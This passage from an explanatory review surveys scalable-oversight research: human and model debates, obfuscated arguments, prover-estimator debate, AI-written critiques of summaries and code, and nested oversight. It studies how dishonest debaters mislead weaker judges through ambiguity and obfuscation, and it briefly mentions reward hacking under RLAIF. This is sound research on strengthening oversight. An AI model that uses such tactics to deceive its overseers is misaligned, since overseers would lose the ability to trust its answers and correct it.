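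"AI Safety via Debate" describes informal trials and gives no win rates. In one, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence in the debate guaranteed to be true. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name details of the picture, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. In another trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated a question from their field in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions.

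### Physics questions and evasive debaters

A team at OpenAI then ran a longer series of debates between people, starting in 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles that confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. According to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), candidates for judge had to answer all five questions on attention and critical reasoning correctly, but also get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

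The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early debates, in which debaters wrote whatever they liked, did not work reliably even when able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. So the team introduced stricter rules, under which debaters state separate claims, object to particular ones and continue with a single disputed claim.

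Ambiguity then became the main problem. A dishonest debater might claim, for example, that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If someone challenges the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If someone challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each count is right on some reading of "between", but he has counted 5 twice, and there are only four primes. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of her opponent saved at the moment he made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the claim she will attack. An AI can be copied this way, and with people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

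Barnes and Christiano describe the problems they found and the rules that fixed them, so their debates are good evidence of how dishonest debaters can win. But they give no accuracy figures, so we can learn little from the debates about how often judges with this kind of help are right.

### The obfuscated argument

Cross-examination did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a few wrong steps without knowing where they are. His opponent knows for some other reason that the conclusion is false, but she cannot find them either.

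Suppose, for example, that two people debate whether 8,051 is prime, and that division is so laborious that neither can try more than a few divisors. The honest debater says it is not prime, because she has run a quick test that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime. If 8,051 were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so he divides that range into eight blocks of eleven numbers and claims that none contains a factor.

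Seven of his eight claims are true. The one about 79 to 89 is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, but none of the participants knows that. The honest debater can only say that at least one claim must be wrong. She has a one in eight chance of picking the right block at random, and must then find 83 among its eleven numbers, so her chance of exposing the error is one in 88. Barnes and Christiano's own example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography with about 10^308 candidate factors.

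The honest debater could instead prove that her test works. But the proof has many steps, and the dishonest debater can reply that one of them is wrong, though he can't tell which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error they can't locate. Spot checks hardly help, because a randomly chosen step will be correct in her proof and almost certainly correct in his argument.

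Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust any argument that depends on it. The obfuscated arguments in their physics debates looked much more like honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. He argues for the subclaim and then repeats the process. Eventually he either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support his answer.

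The debaters in the PSPACE theorem don't have this problem, because unlimited computing power lets them find any error. With ordinary debaters, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check one at a time.

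Iterated amplification has the same problem. Hugh's tree may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and he cannot tell that tree from a sound one without going through all of it.

How often this would happen is uncertain. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and the reply was "Not systematically". A physicist new to the arguments might have found some of the flaws.

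### Putting a probability on each claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits the main claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks one and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim a human can judge. If the bet is right, the prover earns a reward that grows with the size of the estimator's error.

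In the debate about 8,051, the estimator can give each of the eight claims a 7/8 chance of being true, with exactly one false. Suppose, for simplicity, that a human can check any claim at once, and that the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low. Seven times in eight she gains 1/8, and one time in eight she loses 7/8, so her expected gain is 7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0. To make a profit, she would have to know where the factor is. The obfuscated argument worked only because she didn't know that.

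Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator using comparable computing effort can keep her average winnings low. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*. However, the bound allows the estimator much more effort than the prover when each split has many subclaims. It contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split, which is about 17 million for eight subclaims.

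An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof with eight necessary steps has a ρ of 8, because if each step has a 1/8 chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof always fails.

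An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for an argument like the one about the drug and 1/4,096 for one like the eight-step proof. An honest prover will lose if their argument is too delicate, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because their rules provide no way to distinguish a delicate true argument from an obfuscated false one. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

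An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. The corrected theorem still depends on the human at the end answering correctly. It addresses the debaters' limited computing power, but not the misunderstandings and prejudices that worried Irving and Askell.

### Judging summaries of books nobody has read

Meanwhile, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had tried splitting a task with a real language model, training versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). This was probably the first time that splitting a task helped people judge a language model. A person would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have made each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

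A program cut each book into short passages, and the model summarized each one. Paid labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries and chose the better one. The model next summarized batches of these summaries joined together, and labellers judging this step read the joined summaries, not the original text. The process continued until one summary covered the whole book. Two or three rounds of combining were enough even for books of several hundred thousand words.

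For about 5% of books, the summary matched the quality of those written by people. The others were mostly sensible but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, one of the published examples, the best summary by the model trained on labellers' comparisons covers the economic crisis, health care and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but omits his childhood and marriage, which the human summary includes. The best summary by a model trained only to imitate people mentions Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

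The 5% figure measures the model's writing, not how often the labellers would have chosen differently after reading the book. A fixed rule cut up the text, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how many natural tasks people can divide in this way.

Novels are also hard to divide, because a remark in chapter two may matter only in light of the ending. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, but nothing from later in the book. A labeller comparing summaries of the whole book can trace a doubtful statement through the lower summaries to the original passage, but she has no way to notice if the summary of chapter two left the remark out. Ought's judges had the same trouble with missing evidence.

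## AI-written critiques of summaries and code

Confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. To discover that a summary of a long article omits something important, a labeller has to read the article with the summary in mind. If a model that has read the article writes that the summary never mentions the product recall, she only has to search the article for the recall and decide whether it matters. A model's list of possible flaws should therefore help her catch more of them, even if some of its suggestions are wrong, provided she can discard the wrong ones quickly.

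### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could accept with a click, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had planted a subtle flaw.

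Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But labellers may have accepted false critiques, so listing more flaws doesn't prove that they judged better. The planted flaws provide a check, because their writers knew what was wrong. Labellers found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques, each with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

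A simple formula separates the two contributions:

flaws found with help = u + (1 − u) × r

Here u is the share of flaws that a person finds alone, and r is the share of the remaining flaws that the critiques reveal. With u = 0.27 and a total of 0.45, r is 0.18 / 0.73, or about a quarter. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The formula assumes that people who receive critiques still find everything they would have found alone, which is doubtful.

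The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when labellers had help and 73% when labellers had none. Labellers with help listed more critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but the percentages imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people compare answers, as RLHF requires. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. They dropped this design because it needed too much labelling. Their main result is therefore better evidence that critiques help people find flaws than that they help people judge correctly.

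### Flaws a model recognizes but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws it describes. To see how many flaws a model detects but doesn't describe, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer and a person judged how serious each critique was. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the model probably detects some flaws that it fails to explain.

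For summaries, the estimates were better than the critiques for picking answers, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Among the artificial tasks, the estimates were also better for logic puzzles, but the critiques were better for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text, probably because the experimenters checked each critique against the right answer.

A model may detect patterns that it can't turn into a useful critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might identify a labeller by writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be flawed. The guess could be right, but it would give an overseer nothing to check. Conversely, if no programmer knows about some kind of security hole, a model can't learn from human labels to mark code containing it as bad, but a critic might still describe the hole well enough for a programmer to confirm it.

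### Inserted and natural bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programming. They trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to critique Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, trying to choose bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from their rankings through RLHF. The known bugs gave contractors something definite to look for when comparing two critiques, and they often disagreed about which was better when they had no known bug.

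In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT's review noted that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a programmer can confirm in a minute by trying "/safedir2". The same review also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for that to change.

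The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, but say some people could surely have beaten the models.

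Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. This set contained only bugs that a contractor had already noticed, so it left out the ones people tend to miss.

McAleese and colleagues also gave reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a starting point. On natural bugs, raters preferred the combined review to an unaided one 60% of the time, so adding a person did not improve on the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The combined reviews covered more of the serious problems than unaided reviews. They covered no more than CriticGPT did alone, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

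These results all measure the quality of the written review. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions, and they suspect that the critic, which used far less computation, could not spot the bugs in the incorrect ones.

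### Bugs caught against false alarms

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating many critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest total of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

As a hypothetical example, suppose a critique of two passages has a predicted quality of 1.0 and a critique of five has 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. Most of the results used a setting that produced four criticized passages on average.

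How long the list should be depends on what a missed bug costs. OpenAI's later work on code review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, puts the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a 2024 study, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Only part of this difference comes from critiques helping people see flaws, because CriticGPT had selected suspicious answers. Some contractors may also have believed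 a critique that was wrong.

The table compares 1,000 such flags, counting the other 76% as false alarms, with 300 flags from a hypothetical cautious critic, half of which are correct. In this example, each false alarm does further harm equal to the effort of one check, which is the unit for all values.

| | Serious problems found | Net value if each is worth 5 checks | Net value if each is worth 20 checks |
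|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT, 1,000 flags | 240 | −560 | 3,040 |
| Cautious critic, 300 flags | 150 | 300 | 2,550 |

The cautious critic is better for ordinary mistakes, and the critic that flags more is better when missing a problem would be very harmful. Trębacz and colleagues chose caution for the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers use, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks during training, they accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors. A detection rate alone can't show which critic is better, so *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate beside every detection rate.

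### What a person adds to newer critics

The AI critics of 2022 and 2024 are now outdated. CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, while the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can search a whole project and run the program. In October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure measures how often people acted on a comment, which may differ from how often the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues don't compare engineers who use the reviewer with the reviewer alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the engineers still improve on it.

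*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a person working with an AI critic finds everything that each would find alone. In this controlled experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those given an AI review considered most of its points valid, but they concentrated on the places it had marked and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers working alone but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. In the formula for planted flaws, u may have fallen when developers had the AI review. The AI reviews may also have identified few serious problems.

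Field evidence is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in the study acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

People who start from the same critique may also make the same mistakes. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine learning paper with the help of one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, and although agreement can be a good sign, here it may only mean that the critique drew everyone's attention to the same issues. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a design for a document-review tool, guards against this by making reviewers finish their own evaluation before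 they see the AI's. This protects what they would have found alone, but they have to do the whole review by hand.

People can still contribute knowledge that the critic lacks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. An AI reviewer found all five when they were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Other bugs violated only the conventions of a trade. For instance, aircraft maintenance should fall due when either the flying hours or the number of flights reaches a limit, but the code waited for both. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. The samples were tiny, but the misses are easy to explain. The code doesn't state the conventions, and someone who knows the trade could supply them.

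Humans often don't review AI-generated code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

### Omissions and invented flaws

Critiques help most when a person can check the flaws they point out. Whether a person can check an omission depends on where they have to look. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the largest increase was in critiques about missing information. These were easy to check because the summary was at most a paragraph long and the missing fact was somewhere in the source text.

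An omission from a long piece of work is much harder to confirm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which human reviewers rarely do, and one scientist wrote that if a reported bug was real, the paper's core data were wrong. Another scientist thought an AI was right that a check was missing, but this scientist hadn't read all the code, so the check might have been somewhere else. A third confirmed a criticism by asking another AI, whose answer would also need checking.

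Invented flaws cause the same difficulty. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024), CriticGPT objected to a short encryption program because of the name of a library it imported and because it discarded a tag that detects tampering. The paper reports that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on the program was false. A reader who doesn't know the library can't tell which, and may "correct" something that was right. The paper also reports that trainers did sometimes make mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

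A review that finds nothing is even harder to check, because it amounts to a claim that the work has no serious flaw and gives the overseer no particular line to look at. Critics can also systematically miss some kinds of error. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

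With a single round of critique, the judge also sees no reply to the critique. Saunders and colleagues note that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. McAleese and colleagues think a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure with several exchanges, such as debate.

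## Debates between language models, with and without a hidden text

Experimenters have mostly used reading comprehension to test whether debate helps a judge. They take a story and a question from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier, and keep two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters who have read the story each argue for a different answer. The judge reads their arguments and quotations but can't see the story, or sees it only briefly.

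One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer quoted the same remark and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a claim that a judge who can't search the story has to take on trust.

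### Why experimenters hide the story

Hiding the story gives debaters an advantage that experts often have over the people who consult them, such as a doctor who has read a patient's file that the family hasn't seen. Experimenters can create this gap at will and still have an answer key. In the later experiments, a program also compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches as verified, so a dishonest debater can still choose misleading evidence but can't pass off an invented quotation as real.

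Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also give practical reasons for using a hidden text. A judge who can answer from their own knowledge may ignore the debate. Models also tend to concede when they have to defend a false answer in mathematics or science, which makes the judge look better than they are. They concede less often when debating a long story, because it contains quotations that seem to support either answer.

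However, the judge in these debates lacks only knowledge of the hidden text. The judge is usually as able as the debaters and will understand the decisive sentence once someone quotes it. A person overseeing a smarter AI might read the faulty line of a proof and not see the fault. Much of what an AI knows also comes from its training, and a program can't check that knowledge against a text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

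### Quotations that helped and arguments that did not

The first two experiments used people as debaters and judges, and let the judges see the story for a short time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), experienced writers wrote one short argument for each answer, with up to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to search the story and choose an answer.

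On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The quotations helped, probably because workers then knew where to look, but the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

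The two arguments had been written independently, so neither exposed the other's weaknesses. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes and let them abstain. Judges who saw the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

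This was a demanding comparison because the judges who saw no arguments already had much of what a debate could offer. They could search the story, and they had quotations that writers on both sides had picked for them.

### Better results without the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from human judges. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which one person argues for an assigned answer. Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the people arguing, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

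The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The AI consultants were also much worse than human ones at defending a wrong answer, which made the judge's job easier. The model debates therefore failed at least partly because the models debated badly.

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of its argument for each turn, from which a second model chose the one most likely to win over a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The main test with people had 21 judges and 47 questions. In a separate test, judges answered without the debaters or the story. Khan and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

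The table gives accuracies from these experiments. Guessing would score 50%, except that Parrish and colleagues' judges could abstain.

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Five minutes | 72% | – | 75%, with quotations |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | People | None | 84% | 74% | – |
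| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | People | None | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | People | None | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People who read the story score about 89% on hard QuALITY questions. Measured against that score, debate closed 97% of the gap for human judges, raising their accuracy from 60% to 88%. The true share is probably lower, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so readers of the story should score above 89% on them. For the model judge, which scored 92.5% with the story, debate closed about 60% of the gap.

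Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates where they asked no questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone with time to read the story.

### What made the difference

Hiding the story left more for debaters to add, since people with no access to it scored 60%, while people who had 90 seconds with it scored around 68%. But hiding the story can't explain why GPT-4 failed as a debater and GPT-4-Turbo succeeded, because the judges lacked it in both experiments.

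The debaters had improved, and their skill affected how accurately judges decided. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues gave them debates between weaker models. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the side with the right answer more. They became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so choosing the most persuasive of many drafts mainly improved the arguments for wrong ones, and there was no opponent to expose the flaws.

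Much of the debaters' skill was in finding evidence. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Khan and colleagues also ran debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in human judges, who gained from quotations but not from arguments.

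The exchange added little to judges' accuracy. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. However, these short debates over quotations barely tested the prediction in debate theory that the exchange will narrow a long dispute to one point the judge can settle.

### When the judge can see everything

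Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without a hidden text, using model judges. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Debates between GPT-4 models also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on tests such as MMLU, a broad set of school and college questions.

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater on both sides, and four models of different strength were the judges. On the three tasks with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than when answering without the text or a debate. All four judges did best when they read the text themselves.

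Five other tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden. There the results depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as strong as the debaters and had little to learn from them.

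GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative cases, because they were weaker than the debaters but could follow a debate. The ninth task, which used images, showed no clear benefit either.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to use this. This gap in reasoning differs from the gap in knowledge that a judge has when a story is hidden from it, because the right quotation usually settles a question about the story.

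Another 12 failures were on questions about common misconceptions. Six of these occurred because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. Human debaters had used the same trick in the physics debates at OpenAI.

Developers usually train and test models on answering questions directly, so these models may have judged debates poorly partly because they lacked practice. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on debates and comparing them with people. Their results are fairly strong evidence that debate helped little on these tasks with 2024 models, and weaker evidence about human judges.

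### Was consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate's lead over consultancy comes from experiments that made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes. The experiment with human debaters and consultants allows a rough estimate of how much this rule matters. Since wrong consultants there deceived the judge 40% of the time, judges were right in 60% of those cases. An overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% when the consultant was right. For a consultant who is right with probability p,

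accuracy = 0.88 × p + 0.60 × (1 − p)

If the consultant is right half the time (p = 0.5), the estimate is the reported 74%. It reaches debate's 84% when p is about 0.86, and 85% when p is 0.9. So a consultant who is usually right could match or beat debate on overall accuracy. The estimate assumes that judges would treat a reliable consultant as they treated an unreliable one, but in practice they would probably trust him more and catch fewer of his errors.

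Kenton and colleagues (2024) selected the transcripts in which a consultant happened to be defending the answer the model would have chosen. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. Judges were about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether that choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges were slightly less accurate on questions where the model's choice was right but much more accurate where it was wrong. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall when the consultant had no opponent.

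Another part of debate's lead may come from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with model judges and QuALITY questions. In "double consultancy" the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two consultants never respond to each other.

| | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
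| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate scores 9.0 points higher than a single consultant on both easier and harder questions. Hearing a second side accounts for 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones. The debaters' replies to each other can therefore explain at most a small part of the gain on easier questions, and perhaps two-fifths on harder ones.

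The criticism is largely right about overall accuracy. A lead over a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time does not show that debate beats ordinary use of a good model. But the same experiments suggest that an opponent helps the judge notice when a usually reliable model is wrong, which matters more than overall accuracy to an overseer worried about approving wrong answers.

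### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. A strong model attempted a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the solver defends its own answer without a critic.

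Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because it flatters a judge who approves everything. They used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. For right answers the score is

F1 = 2 × right answers approved / (2 × right answers approved + wrong answers approved + right answers rejected)

and the score for wrong answers has the same form. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100. Accuracy is 80%, but the F1 is 160 / 180, or 0.89, for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so the average is only 0.44.

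On this measure, debate beat open consultancy in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The gains were 14.0 points in one programming pairing (7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) and 14.0 and 15.7 points in the two puzzle pairings. In these three pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers under debate than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, both on programming.

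In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the answer alone, while in the unsuccessful pairings the two were about equal. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

The judges also used the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues found that, with a critic present, judges in the successful pairings had checked the matter themselves in at least 91% of the cases they judged correctly. In one unsuccessful pairing, that rate fell from between 67% and 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one. That judge summarized the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony and did not test it.

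The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis. It still suggests measuring, before anyone relies on debate, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

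For these model judges, a single critique gave almost all of the benefit of a debate, contrary to what McAleese and colleagues had suspected. Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict.

A critic that is better than the judge can help, but the judge may still do worse as the system under review gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with models playing four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. It expressed the gap between overseer and overseen system in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to get about 9% of the maximum score.

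Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then helps oversee the next, much as in Christiano's bootstrapping. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in strength, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Long chains lower the rate further. If each step worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, a chain of four would work 66% of the time. Elasky and colleagues' result is compatible with this decline, because a critic can improve a judge's verdicts even as those verdicts become less reliable overall.

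### Training a model by debate

The main purpose of debate is to train models, but the experiments with finished models leave this out. A judge who does well against today's arguments may do badly once a model has spent thousands of training steps learning what persuades that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

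In the ordinary set-up, the judge voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate set-up, the model also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a critique before the vote. The critic's reward was the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

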